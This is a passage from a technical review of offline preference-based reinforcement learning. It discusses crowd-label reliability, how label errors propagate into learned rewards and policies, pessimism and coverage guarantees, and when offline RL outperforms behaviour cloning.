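The researchers compared three ways of learning the reward, then trained policies on each learned reward with the same algorithm. The plain Bradley–Terry model treated every label as correct, while majority voting kept the most common answer for each pair. The third method, Deep Crowd-BT, led to the best final policies in Seaquest and Enduro. In Breakout and BeamRider, majority voting performed similarly to Deep Crowd-BT by the end of training but took longer to reach that level. The plain model performed similarly only in BeamRider.

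Zhang and Kashima also removed parts of Deep Crowd-BT to see which ones mattered. In Seaquest, ignoring other people's labels made little difference, but also removing the reward estimate made the policy much worse. In Breakout, ignoring other people's labels made the policy worse, yet removing both inputs, which leaves ordinary Crowd-BT, gave a slightly better result than the full model. They suspect that the simpler model overfitted less. The Breakout result doesn't support their conclusion that combining the two inputs overcomes the drawbacks of each.

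The simulation also couldn't show one of the main expected benefits of modelling difficulty, because each simulated annotator was equally likely to err on an easy pair and a hard one, as Crowd-BT assumes. A model that accounts for difficulty should help more with people, who presumably make most of their mistakes on hard pairs.

The experiment shows that the method can handle one kind of random error. It doesn't test the argument about the sports fan, because no real people labelled anything and Zhang and Kashima didn't compare the policies with policies cloned from demonstrations. To test that argument, the same non-experts would have to both judge the games and play them.

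### Weighting a crowd's votes

Two later studies also estimate reliability, although both let the program act in its environment during training. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, have everyone in a crowd of $M$ people label every pair. They write person $i$'s answer on pair $k$ as $f_i(x_k)$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and combine the answers with

$$\hat y_k = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{M} \hat v_i\, f_i(x_k)\right)$$

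The weights $\hat v_i$ come from the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix of people's answers. A person whose answers usually match those of other reliable people gets a large weight. The method needs no correct answers to check against, but it assumes that people make mistakes independently.

Chhan and colleagues simulated 100 crowds at each of three sizes (7, 11 and 15 people), with individual error rates mostly between 15% and 40%. The weighted vote was more accurate than a simple majority in about 90% of the crowds, usually by less than four percentage points. It helped most when some members were much more reliable than others. In nearly all crowds, it made fewer mistakes than the crowd's best member.

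The weights can also reveal a disagreement about goals, depending on which behaviour people see. In a test with a hopping robot, 11 simulated people preferred forward speed and 4 preferred height. Early in the robot's training, the two groups' weights fell on opposite sides of zero. With 150 people in a similar split, a clustering program separated the groups almost perfectly, so an engineer could have learned a reward for each. Later in training, the robot had learned to do both at once, so the groups gave the same answers and the method could no longer tell them apart.

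In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) collect a simpler kind of judgment, whether an action was right or wrong. If a trainer is consistent with probability $C$, each "right" multiplies the weight on that action by $C/(1-C)$. The factor is 9 for a trainer at 0.9, 1.5 for one at 0.6, and about 0.4 for one at 0.3, so a "right" from the last trainer lowers the action's weight.

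The program had to estimate each trainer's reliability, $C$. In a small Pac-Man game, a version that assumed $C$ was 0.8 did badly when the true value was much lower, while the version that estimated $C$ did well throughout. Four simulated trainers, with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, then helped a program control blood sugar in simulated diabetes patients. For one virtual adult, the share of time in the healthy range rose from 61% without feedback to 80% with feedback on random actions, and to 89% with feedback on the actions the program was least sure about.

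These figures are weak evidence about using non-experts for offline learning, because the program already had a reward and the simulated trainers based their judgments on a policy that had learned the task. Judging an insulin dose is also much closer to expert work than comparing two videos.

### Random error and shared bias

If people make mistakes independently, more labels can make up for low skill. Suppose each annotator picks the better segment 70% of the time. The majority vote of nine such annotators is right about 90% of the time, so their nine labels are worth roughly one from an expert with 90% accuracy. The nine labels may still cost less than the expert's one. The reward model also averages out mistakes across different pairs, because similar situations appear in many segments.

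In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off using labels that a script had flipped at random. Their method filters out labels that its reward model rates as unlikely, and reverses any label the model gives a probability below one in a thousand. With 500 labels, a walking robot's return fell from 909 when 10% of the labels were wrong to 493 when 30% were. Doubling the labels raised it to 741. In a button-pressing task, the success rate fell from 99.9% to 38.8%, and doubling the labels raised it to 80%. These experiments also used live training, where bad labels can affect which data the program collects next.

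In the offline setting, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* tested FB-PbRL with up to 20% of the script-generated preference labels flipped. FB-PbRL's average return on four tasks with a four-legged robot fell gradually but stayed above that of the competing methods. Its return with a walking robot was largely stable until the error rate reached 20%, when it dropped noticeably. This is good evidence that pre-training on the log helps with random mistakes. The paper's claim of robustness under realistic supervision goes too far, because people's mistakes aren't usually random.

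More labels can't remove a mistake that everyone shares. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates this with a true reward $w^{*\top}x$ and a biased teacher who judges by

$$(w^* + \mu v)^\top x$$

where $x$ describes the thing the teacher is judging, $v$ is the direction of the bias and $\mu$ is its size. With more of this teacher's labels, a reward model gets closer to $w^* + \mu v$, and never to $w^*$. For example, if annotators all overrate robots that move fast, another thousand labels will only make the program surer that speed is good. Estimating reliability may make matters worse, because the one annotator who notices that the fast robot is about to fall will disagree with the rest and get a low weight.

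Li, Kethireddy and Das studied errors between these two extremes by training programs with RIME's filter and varying which labels were wrong. The table gives average returns for a running robot.

| Which labels are wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Pairs with similar movements | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Pairs the reward model rates as nearly equal | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |

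The last row is less alarming than it looks because the simulation reversed every label on those pairs. A person who couldn't tell the segments apart would guess and get about half of them right. The pattern also didn't hold for a walking robot, where errors on nearly equal pairs did less damage than random errors at error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The filter often didn't help. On the running task, at least one method without a filter did as well or better in 94% of the cases.

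An experiment with machine annotators suggests that an annotator's error rate is a poor guide to how useful their labels are, because errors on similar pairs can be fairly harmless. Li, Kethireddy and Das used a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to compare pictures of a pole on a moving cart. It got 46% of the pairs wrong, but mostly when the pictures were nearly identical. A policy trained using its labels had a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for one trained with the same share of random errors (closer to zero is better).

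### Labels from real people

*RIME* describes a 10% error rate as enough to hurt performance badly, and crowd studies often find higher rates. Chhan and colleagues cite an earlier study of human preferences with error rates between 12% and 37%, and *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) calls about 25% a realistic rate of disagreement among annotators. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to judge a hopping robot's backflips, telling them only the goal. Nearly 40% of their answers contradicted an expert-written reward. With 100 of these answers, the filtering method still taught the robot to do consecutive backflips.

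It's hard to know how many of the students' answers were mistakes, because the experts' reward is one opinion about what makes a good backflip and the students may have cared about something else. The same problem affects the pen-turning datasets, where most human labels contradict the official reward.

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test with real non-experts. They paid about 100 people from many professions to label data, none of whom had worked on reinforcement learning or robotics. They then trained offline policies on the crowd's labels, a script's labels and the hand-written task reward. These are average scores for the standard reward model and implicit Q-learning, with success rates in per cent for the driving tasks.

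| Tasks | Task reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping, running and walking | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Robot hand | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Simulated driving | 70 | 63 | 71 |

The crowd's results came close to the script's in the first two rows. The locomotion result is weak evidence, since policies trained on many of those logs can do well without a useful reward. In the first three rows, the researchers scored policies by the same reward that the script used to label segments, which gives the script an advantage.

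The driving tasks are a fairer test because they measure whether the car completes the manoeuvre. Almost all of the crowd's lead came from a left turn, where its labels led to a 70% success rate, compared with 53% for a hand-written reward with eight components. Many adults already know how to judge traffic, so this result fits the sports-fan argument well. In five Atari games, the crowd's labels also did at least as well as the script's, though the difference was tiny in three. In Breakout, the crowd's labels led to a score of 33.5 and the script's to 3.0, but the true reward led to 79.9.

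Yuan and colleagues gave their crowd annotators written standards for judging clips, along with five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. The researchers also mixed in pairs they had labelled themselves, and discarded labels from annotators who did badly on them. On the left-turn task, the examples and this filter each improved accuracy, and agreement with the researchers eventually reached 98%. Some of that agreement is automatic, because the filter removes people who disagree with the researchers. The filter also can't correct a bias that the researchers share. Still, a few hours of an expert's time may be enough to get useful labels from a large crowd.

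The crowd agreed well on one driving task, but its members may not all have had the same goal. When *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* reused the crowd's labels, none of the reward models it tested predicted those labels well, and choosing questions carefully worked no better than choosing them at random. The paper suggests that annotators may have had different preferences, which a single reward can't capture.

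Smaller studies suggest that expertise isn't the main reason human and scripted labels lead to different results. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collected labels from four people outside robotics. Policies trained on these labels scored 85.6 at opening a door and 70.4 at opening a drawer, compared with 84.0 and 71.2 for scripted labels. The biggest drop from scripted to human labels, from 108.1 to 90.8, was on a walking dataset labeled by Kim and colleagues, who are researchers in the field. In the other direction, An and colleagues found that Preference Transformer, combined with conservative Q-learning, did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones.

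When the labels are very poor, a few demonstrations from someone who can do the task can help a lot. *TREND* (2025) combines one to three demonstrations with three reward models, each of which supplies the others with the labels it rates most likely to be correct. With 40% of the labels wrong, it succeeded about 80% of the time. On three robot-arm tasks, this was roughly 40 to 70 percentage points better than other methods with the same number of demonstrations.

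## How errors in a learned reward reach the policy

A reward model can fit a thousand comparisons as well as possible and still lead the policy to one of the worst actions available. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves this with a choice among four actions, which can be pictured as four routes for a delivery robot. Crossing a flower bed subtracts 1 point and going fast adds 0.1, and the reward model has to learn both weights from comparisons. Annotators compare route A with route B 999 times, but B with C only once.

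| Route | Crosses the flower bed | Fast | True reward | Learned reward after one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | −0.9 | 1.5 |
| B | yes | no | −1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| D | no | yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |

An annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry model wrongly prefers B to C about 27% of the time. Suppose this happens in the only comparison of B with C. No other label gives information about the flower bed, because A and B both cross it. Fitting the reward therefore raises the weight on crossing to about 1.4, the highest value the example's size limit allows. The policy then picks A and loses one point compared with D. Adding a thousand more comparisons of A with B would not correct the mistake.

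This is reward overoptimisation, in which the policy scores well on the reward model but badly on the true task. Because training favours the highest-scoring actions, it steers the policy towards those the model overrates. If the model had underrated the flower bed instead, the policy would still have picked D and the error would have done no harm. Zhu and colleagues connect their result to Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding that a policy's true reward first rises and then falls as it trains against a learned reward.

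Errors in a learned reward are harder to overcome than noise in logged rewards. Noise makes the logged reward too high on some rows and too low on others, so the errors tend to average out as the log grows. A reward model makes the same error on every similar row, so relabelling a larger log repeats the error. These errors also add up over long tasks. Suppose the model gives an agent 0.05 points for each step it rests in a corner, which should earn nothing. With $\gamma = 0.99$, resting there forever has a discounted return of 5 under the learned reward, which is more than a single reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

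### What ordinary pessimism misses

Most offline algorithms are more pessimistic about actions that have less support in the log. This protects against reward errors on behaviour that the log lacks, because the algorithm avoids that behaviour whatever reward the model predicts. It also partly explains why policies can do well with wrong rewards on some logs.

A count-based penalty gives little protection when the log has plenty of data on a behaviour that annotators have rarely judged. Suppose the robot's log holds 1,000 trips on each route. The penalty of Rashidinejad and colleagues then lowers each route's score by only about 0.07, while the reward model overrates route A by about 2.4. Once the learned rewards are in the log, a row doesn't show whether its reward is based on a hundred comparisons or one.

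Choosing pairs at random leaves rare behaviours with few labels. A hundred comparisons involve 200 segments, so a behaviour that makes up 1% of a million-row log appears in 10,000 rows but only about two labelled segments. The log may be large enough to predict what the behaviour leads to, but two segments are far too few to establish whether people like it.

### Pessimism about the reward itself

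Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r = \theta^\top \phi$. For each labelled pair $i$, let $x_i$ be the difference between the two options' features. They measure the error in the fitted weights $\hat\theta$ by

$$\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert_\Sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top x_i\big)^2}$$

where $\theta^*$ holds the true weights and $\Sigma$ is the average of $x_i x_i^\top$. This is the typical error in the predicted reward difference between options that annotators compared. It shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $d$ features and $n$ comparisons, so by this measure the usual maximum-likelihood fit works. In the flower-bed example, however, the measure is only about 0.07, because 999 of the 1,000 pairs don't involve the faulty weight. The policy is free to choose between options that nobody compared,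 where the error is much larger.

Their remedy is to keep every set of weights that lies within the error bound, and to judge each policy by the least favourable of them:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \min_{\theta \in \Theta}\ \theta^\top\big(\phi(\pi) - v\big)$$

Here $\Theta$ is the set of plausible weights, $\phi(\pi)$ is the average features the policy produces, and $v$ is the features of a reference option. If route C is the reference, $v$ is zero. A large negative weight on crossing is still plausible after one vote, so A and B get low scores. D's score depends only on the weight for speed, which the 999 comparisons of A with B measure well. The pessimistic policy picks D, or C if the value of speed is still in doubt, and loses at most 0.1.

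Zhu and colleagues prove that in this example the best-fit policy loses at least 0.1 points on average however many comparisons there are. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. More generally, apart from constants, its loss is at most

$$\Lambda\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \Lambda = \big\lVert \Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\phi(\pi^*) - v\big)\big\rVert$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number $\Lambda$ plays the part that $C^*$ plays for the log, but it measures how well the *comparisons* cover the difference between the best policy and the reference. They also prove that no method can improve on this dependence by more than a constant factor.

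The choice of reference matters because comparisons only measure differences in reward, so a pessimistic estimate of a policy's reward has to be relative to something else. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data. In the flower-bed example that would be route B, which appears in all 1,000 comparisons. The method would then choose the route with the highest pessimistic estimate of its advantage over B. A is the only candidate, since a single vote can't establish that C or D beats B. The pessimistic policy would therefore cross the flower bed whichever way that vote went. With this reference, $\Lambda$ rises from about 1 to about 32, and the guarantee becomes useless.

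The theory also depends on the reward being linear in its features. For nonlinear functions such as neural networks, the error bound includes a term that extra comparisons don't remove, and Zhu and colleagues leave open how to get rid of it.

### Guarantees for whole trajectories

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cover tasks with many steps and rewards of almost any form, including rewards that depend on the whole trajectory. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, first finds the reward function that makes the annotators' choices most likely. It then keeps every candidate whose log-likelihood falls within a fixed margin of the best one. On the single vote about the flower bed, the true weights score only about 1.1 lower than the best fit, so a margin of 2 or 3 would normally keep them in the set. Finally, FREEHAND chooses

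$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \min_{r \in \mathcal R}\Big(J(\pi; r) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)]\Big)$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the set of remaining rewards, $J(\pi; r)$ is the policy's expected return under reward $r$, and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference source of trajectories. Pace and colleagues subtract the same kind of baseline in their analysis of simulated comparisons.

Zhan and colleagues recommend using the logged trajectories as the reference. With high probability, the chosen policy is then at least as good as the logged behaviour. This safeguard is useful but can be weak, because route A really is better than route B.

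For $N$ labelled pairs, the shortfall from the best policy is at most about

$$C_r\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $\mathcal N$ measures how many different reward functions the model can represent. The true reward must be among them. The coverage term $C_r$ compares two errors, taking the worst case over all candidate rewards. One is the error in the predicted difference between the best policy and the reference, and the other is the typical error on labelled pairs.

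The constant $\kappa$ reflects how little annotators reveal when one option is far better than the other. They choose the better one almost every time, so their answers hardly distinguish a large gap from a huge one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\kappa$ is about 5 if the returns of two trajectories differ by at most 1, and about 150 if they can differ by 5. The number of comparisons the guarantee requires grows with $\kappa^2$, so it is nearly 900 times larger in the second case. This is a worst-case calculation, but it's a reason to avoid pairs with an obvious winner.

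Coverage is the other expensive part. When the reward can be any function of the trajectory, $C_r$ can be as large as the square root of

$$C_{\text{tr}} = \max_\tau \frac{d^{\pi^*}(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}$$

which compares how often the best policy and the log produce each complete trajectory. This is much more demanding than covering each step. Suppose the logging policy picks the right action half the time at each of 20 steps, and actions have predictable effects. Coverage of individual steps is 2, but coverage of the full correct sequence is $2^{20}$, or about a million. Simpler reward functions can make $C_r$ much smaller.

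If the dynamics are unknown, FREEHAND also keeps a set of plausible transition models and plans for the worst combination of model and reward. This adds an error term that needs only step-by-step coverage, even when the reward depends on the whole trajectory. The search over policies and worst-case rewards is a larger obstacle because it is computationally hard. Zhan and colleagues propose a more practical version that turns the limit on plausible rewards into a penalty.

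They also analyse having annotators compare two actions in the same state by their long-run value. This removes the need for trajectory coverage and keeps $\kappa$ small, because two actions usually differ in value by less than two whole trajectories do. The guarantee requires that the best action is rarely only slightly better than another, and that the comparisons cover every action. Comparing actions also shifts the difficulty to the annotator, who has to foresee where each action leads.

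### Why two results on coverage seem to conflict

Zhan and colleagues prove that step-by-step coverage isn't enough for learning from comparisons of whole trajectories, even if the true reward is a sum of step rewards. Ren and Xie need only step-by-step coverage for what looks like the same problem, with a guarantee for comparisons that grows with the fourth power of the horizon. Both results can be correct because the proofs use different assumptions about the logged data.

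The impossibility proof uses a task in which only the last two steps matter, and each offers a choice between actions $a$ and $b$. In one world, $a$ earns 1 point each time and $b$ earns nothing. In the other, the rewards are reversed. The log contains only trajectories that end in $a$ then $b$, or $b$ then $a$. Each trajectory earns 1 point in both worlds, so a label is equally likely to favor either trajectory in a comparison, and no number of labels can identify the true world. The best policy earns 2 points by repeating the better action, but a learner has to guess which action that is, so any policy it chooses falls short by 1 point on average over the two worlds.

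If the two endings are equally common, each action makes up half the log at each step, so step-by-step coverage is 2, which is good. But trajectory coverage is infinite, because no logged trajectory takes the same action twice.

Ren and Xie assume that one policy produced both trajectories in every pair, and that it chose each action from the current state alone. Such a policy can't produce this log. If it independently picks $a$ half the time at each step, a quarter of the trajectories end in $a$ then $a$ and another quarter in $b$ then $b$. One pair in eight then contains both of these endings, and a Bradley–Terry annotator picks the better one 88% of the time.

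The key step in their proof shows exactly where this assumption enters. Let $g$ be the error in a candidate's reward for each step, $\mu$ the logging policy and $C$ the step-by-step coverage of policy $\pi$. Then

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_h g(s_h,a_h)\Big]\Big)^2 \le H\,C\;\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\Big(\sum_h g(s_h,a_h)\Big)^2\Big]$$

If the inequality holds, a reward that predicts the totals of logged trajectories well must also predict the return of $\pi$ fairly well. In the two-step task, confusing the two worlds gives an error of $+1$ for $a$ and $-1$ for $b$. For the policy that always picks $a$, the left side is $2^2 = 4$. With the memoryless log, the expectation on the right is 2 and $HC$ is 4, so the inequality holds comfortably. With the log from the impossibility proof, the errors cancel in every trajectory, so the right side is zero and the inequality fails.

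Zhan and colleagues prove another lower bound, in which the number of comparisons must grow with trajectory coverage. Its hard case gives a different reward only to a trajectory that takes the same action at every step. Ren and Xie require the reward to be a sum of step rewards, which this one isn't when the task has several steps. They also need a value network that can represent the update for every candidate reward and policy. Their constants for the preference model may be large too, because longer trajectories allow bigger gaps in return, and annotators' choices carry less information when the gap is big.

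Many real logs violate the memoryless assumption. The maze controller stores its next waypoint, and people's actions depend on what they have just done. Pooling data from several operators causes the same problem even if each operator is memoryless, because the operator's identity links early and late actions in a trajectory. The more favourable result may therefore not apply to such logs, although few will have errors that cancel as perfectly as those in the proof.

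Shorter segments can help with this problem, because comparing the last two steps separately would immediately distinguish $a$ from $b$. However, Christiano and colleagues found that people judge very short clips less efficiently. Simulated trajectories can also help. The log shows what each action does at each step, so the method of Pace and colleagues could simulate the two missing endings for an annotator to compare.

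### Separating the log from the labels

The bounds of Zhan and colleagues and of Ren and Xie count only labelled pairs, but a typical project has a huge log and few labels. Yang and colleagues give OPRIDE a bound that treats the two separately. With $N$ for the size of the log and $K$ for the number of queries, the shortfall is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C^\dagger L_1}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa\, d_E\, L_2}{(1-\gamma)\,K}}$$

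where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are logarithms that grow only slowly with the amount of data and the number of candidate functions.

The left-hand term is the error from a limited log. This term relies on the assumptions that the log covers the best policy's behaviour, as measured by $C^\dagger$, and that the value functions and policies considered include the best ones. The value functions must also be able to represent every update the algorithm makes.

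The right-hand term is the error from limited labels. Its derivation assumes that annotators follow the preference model and that the possible differences in return have a finite Eluder dimension $d_E$. This dimension is roughly the length of the longest series of comparisons in which the earlier answers never determine the next one.

Suppose the log contributes 5 points of error and the labels contribute 15. An unlimited log would only reduce the total from 20 to 15, while four times as many labelled comparisons would reduce it to 12.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound therefore shows why relabelling a larger log can't repair a poor reward model.

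However, the theorem lets the program run its chosen policies to produce new trajectories for annotators to compare, which isn't possible with a fixed log. For queries that come only from the log, Yang and colleagues add a third term,

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\, L_3}{(1-\gamma)\,N}}$$

where $L_3$ is another logarithm and $C$ measures how well the log covers the states that the best policy visits. They omit the proof of this term. The two-step task appears to meet all the stated conditions, with a state coverage of 1 and an action coverage of 2, yet nobody can learn it from comparisons of logged trajectories. The log-only bound therefore seems to need another assumption, such as a memoryless logging policy.

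The analysed algorithm also differs from the one in the experiments. It returns an average of the policies it used to generate queries, and it leaves out the discount adjustment that OPRIDE uses against overoptimisation.

### Penalties that a program can compute

An exact search over worst-case rewards is usually too hard, so Zhu and colleagues suggest approximating it with conservative Q-learning, implicit Q-learning or ATAC, or by adding a term that keeps the policy close to the one that produced the data. In their setting, the data consists of the options that annotators compared, so a policy that stays near the data also stays near what people have judged. This is less true when annotators label only a few hundred segments of a large log, and the constraint should then be stronger than one chosen from the size of the log alone.

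Another approach is to lower the reward wherever it is uncertain. Yang and colleagues tested one such method, Provable Data Sharing, by adding it to Preference Transformer with ten queries per task. On ten robot-arm tasks, the average score fell from 31.4 to 25.0. The penalty raised the score for sliding a plate from 4.9 to 37.3, but it cut the score for pushing an object past a wall from 74.8 to 3.4. On six mazes with a four-legged robot, the average barely changed, from 50.4 to 51.7. On five Atari games with human labels, the penalty lowered four of the scores. Ten queries leave almost every reward uncertain, so a penalty may easily outweigh the little information the labels provide.

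OPRIDE leaves the rewards alone and lowers the discount instead. It measures how much the estimates of its value functions vary for each logged state and action. In each batch of training data, it then sets

$$\hat\gamma(s,a) = \begin{cases}\gamma_{\text{small}} & \text{if the variance is in the top } m\% \text{ of the batch}\\ \gamma & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose an action earns 0.5 points and leads to a state worth 50. The action is worth 50 with a discount of 0.99 but only 35.5 with $\gamma_{\text{small}} = 0.7$. With the smaller discount, the policy will prefer an alternative worth 40 if the models' predictions for that alternative agree.

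The fairest test of the discount uses the same random choice of queries for every method. These are normalised returns on seven robot-arm tasks.

| Task | Preference Transformer | With reward penalty | With lower discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick from a bin | 31.9 | 53.4 | 71.9 |
| Press a button past a wall | 58.8 | 59.4 | 77.2 |
| Close a door | 65.1 | 62.4 | 72.3 |
| Close a tap | 57.8 | 46.2 | 59.4 |
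| Insert a peg | 16.8 | 12.4 | 13.8 |
| Reach a point | 82.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| Sweep | 8.0 | 8.0 | 28.7 |
| Average | 45.8 | 46.6 | 58.1 |

The lower discount added about 12 points on average, mostly from three tasks. Some of the gain over plain Preference Transformer may come from averaging several reward models, which OPRIDE also does. With random queries for both, the lower discount scored 11.5 points higher than penalising the reward. Yang and colleagues report a much larger gap, with averages of 83.5 and 46.6, but OPRIDE's scores in that comparison come from queries it chose itself, while the reward penalty's scores are identical to those with random queries.

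Lowering the discount has two weaknesses as a form of pessimism. It reduces only the value of later rewards, so it wouldn't help with the flower bed, where the inflated reward arrives immediately. It also makes an uncertain action look better when future values are negative. If the next state is worth −50, cutting the discount from 0.99 to 0.7 raises its contribution from −49.5 to −35. Comparisons don't determine the level of the reward, so an engineer has to make sure the learned values are positive.

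Disagreement can also be a poor guide to error. OPRIDE's reward models share all layers except the last and learn from the same few answers, so they may make the same mistakes. The rule also flags a fixed share of each batch, however much the models disagree. A smoother version, which lowers the discount gradually as the variance rises, performed almost identically, averaging 83.6 over the same seven tasks.

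Results from Yang and colleagues suggest that the method is sensitive to $\gamma_{\text{small}}$, although they describe it as robust to this choice. On four tasks, the full method averaged 84.7 with $\gamma_{\text{small}} = 0.7$ and the top 30% of each batch flagged. Changing $\gamma_{\text{small}}$ to 0.5 or 0.95 lowered the average to 74.1 and 71.0, respectively, and flagging 10% or 50% of the batch lowered it to 70.8 and 73.9. These losses are about as large as the gain from the lower discount in the test with random queries. An engineer without a true reward would have no direct way to find the best settings.

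## Which route gives the better policy

One way to test the learning method separately from the quality of its reward is to give offline reinforcement learning the true reward on every row and see whether it beats cloning. If it can't beat cloning with correct rewards, it is unlikely to do so with rewards learned from comparisons. Kumar and colleagues compared the two methods in theory and in experiments, and found that which one does better depends largely on how far the data departs from perfect expert behaviour.

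### Near-expert data

Their theorems cover tasks in which no trajectory can earn more than 1 in total, such as a grasp that either succeeds or fails. The cloned policy copies the frequency of each action in every logged state, and acts at random in states the log doesn't contain. Its expected shortfall from the best policy is at most about

$$\frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|S|H}{N}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $N$ is the number of rows. For a pessimistic algorithm that subtracts a penalty from rewards with little data behind them, the shortfall is at most about

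$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|S|H}{N}$$

Both formulas leave out constants and logarithms. In the bound for cloning, the right-hand term comes from states missing from the logged data, so it shrinks as more data is collected. The left-hand term comes from the demonstrator's departures from the best policy. More data doesn't reduce this term, because the clone only learns to copy those departures more exactly.

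Take a horizon of 100, 100 states and a million rows, and set the constants and logarithms to 1.

| $C^*$ | Bound for cloning | Bound for pessimistic reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1.001 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.11 |

A $C^*$ of 1.01 roughly describes a demonstrator who visits the right states but takes a wrong action 1% of the time. Increasing $C^*$ from 1 to 1.01 raises cloning's bound from 0.01 to 0.51 and hardly affects the other bound. The two bounds cross when $C^*$ is about 1.002. With 100 million rows, they cross closer to 1, and at a $C^*$ of 1.001 cloning's bound is still 0.05 while the other bound has fallen to 0.01.

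These are upper limits on the loss, and they allow for each wrong action to ruin the whole task. Many mistakes do far less harm, so a cloned policy may do much better than 0.51 suggests. The result for perfect data is firmer, because Kumar and colleagues prove that when $C^*$ is exactly 1, no offline method can guarantee a shortfall much below $|S|H/N$ on every task. Cloning already achieves this, up to logarithmic factors. Both methods have to guess in states missing from the log, and rewards recorded in other states don't help.

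The $H$ in that term can be misleading. If each demonstration lasts about $H$ steps, a million rows are 10,000 demonstrations, and $|S|H/N$ is the number of states divided by the number of demonstrations. For a fixed number of demonstrations, the term therefore doesn't depend on the horizon, which agrees with what Foster and colleagues found for log-loss cloning. A long task is not in itself a problem for cloning, at least when the expert is perfect and returns stay bounded.

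In practice $C^*$ is rarely 1, because demonstrators make mistakes and conditions change between recording and use. Suppose every demonstration began with the cup on the left of the table, and the robot now also has to pick up cups on the right. Even if the expert acted perfectly, the log has too little data on states with the cup on the right, so $C^*$ is above 1.

### Critical states

Kumar and colleagues also describe tasks where rewards should help even when the data is almost perfect. They call a state non-critical if a large set of actions is within a small amount $\varepsilon/H$ of the best one in value, and all the other actions are worse by a clear margin $\Delta$. The choice of action matters much more in the remaining states, which are critical.

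A robot crossing a wide room can take many routes to the door, but it has to steer accurately through the doorway. An arm reaching for a cup can approach it in many ways and needs precision only when its fingers close. By contrast, every state is critical on a path along a cliff edge, because one wrong step anywhere ends the task.

In the open room, rewards let an algorithm identify which directions are good enough. With enough data for each state, its chance of choosing a bad direction falls exponentially, while cloning's corresponding error falls only in proportion to $1/N$. At the doorway, rewards don't help in this way, because the algorithm must find the same precise action that cloning copies. Kumar and colleagues therefore assume that any policy spends at most about $1/H$ of its time in critical states, or one step in a hundred when the horizon is 100. Under this condition, they prove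 that one offline algorithm has a worst-case loss no larger than cloning's.

However, the proof requires both that every action appear several times in every state and that $C^*$ be at most $1 + 1/N$, and these requirements conflict. If a log of $N$ rows meets the second, fewer than one row on average can contain an action that the best policy would never take, so the log can't contain several examples of every bad action. The theorem explains why rewards might help, but it doesn't establish that they do on data this close to perfect.

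A small experiment on three 10-by-10 grid worlds, ranging from one with a single critical state to a cliff walk, supports the general idea. Cloning did best when the log came from the optimal policy and the starting positions stayed the same. When the researchers changed the distribution of starting positions but kept the recorded actions optimal, both offline reinforcement-learning methods did much better than cloning.

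### Stitching

Rewards should help most when the log contains all the parts of a good trajectory but no complete example of one. Recognising good actions one at a time is not enough to join those parts, because the value of an early action depends on what the policy will do later.

Suppose some logged trips run from A to B, and reaching C from B earns 1 point. Only 10% of the trips through B continue to C, and the rest earn nothing. From A, the robot can also go to D, which always earns 0.3 points. If we ignore discounting and judge each action by what the logged behaviour did next, going to B is worth 0.1, so D looks better. The same calculation shows that a robot already at B should go to C. Once the policy does that, going to B is worth 1, and a second round of improvement changes the choice at A from D to B.

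Some methods evaluate the logged behaviour, improve it once, and then stop. Kumar and colleagues proved that further rounds can help when the logged behaviour seldom takes high-value actions, and they found the same pattern in grid-world experiments with noisy data. Another shortcut is to clone only the highest-return trajectories, but this can't recover a route from A to C if no single trajectory covers the whole distance.

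The counter-clockwise lap in the maze is an easier case of stitching. Moving in the right direction earns an immediate reward on every part of the route, so a policy can learn much of the task from nearby rewards. This may be why advantage-weighted regression was enough for Shin and colleagues. Someone who could record a few complete laps would need stitching less.

### Can noisy data beat expert data?

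Kumar and colleagues argue that offline reinforcement learning with noisy data can beat cloning with the same amount of expert data. The intuition is reasonable. Recordings of a perfect driver don't show how to get back from the edge of the road, because the driver never drifts there. Recordings with some mistakes may include the recovery.

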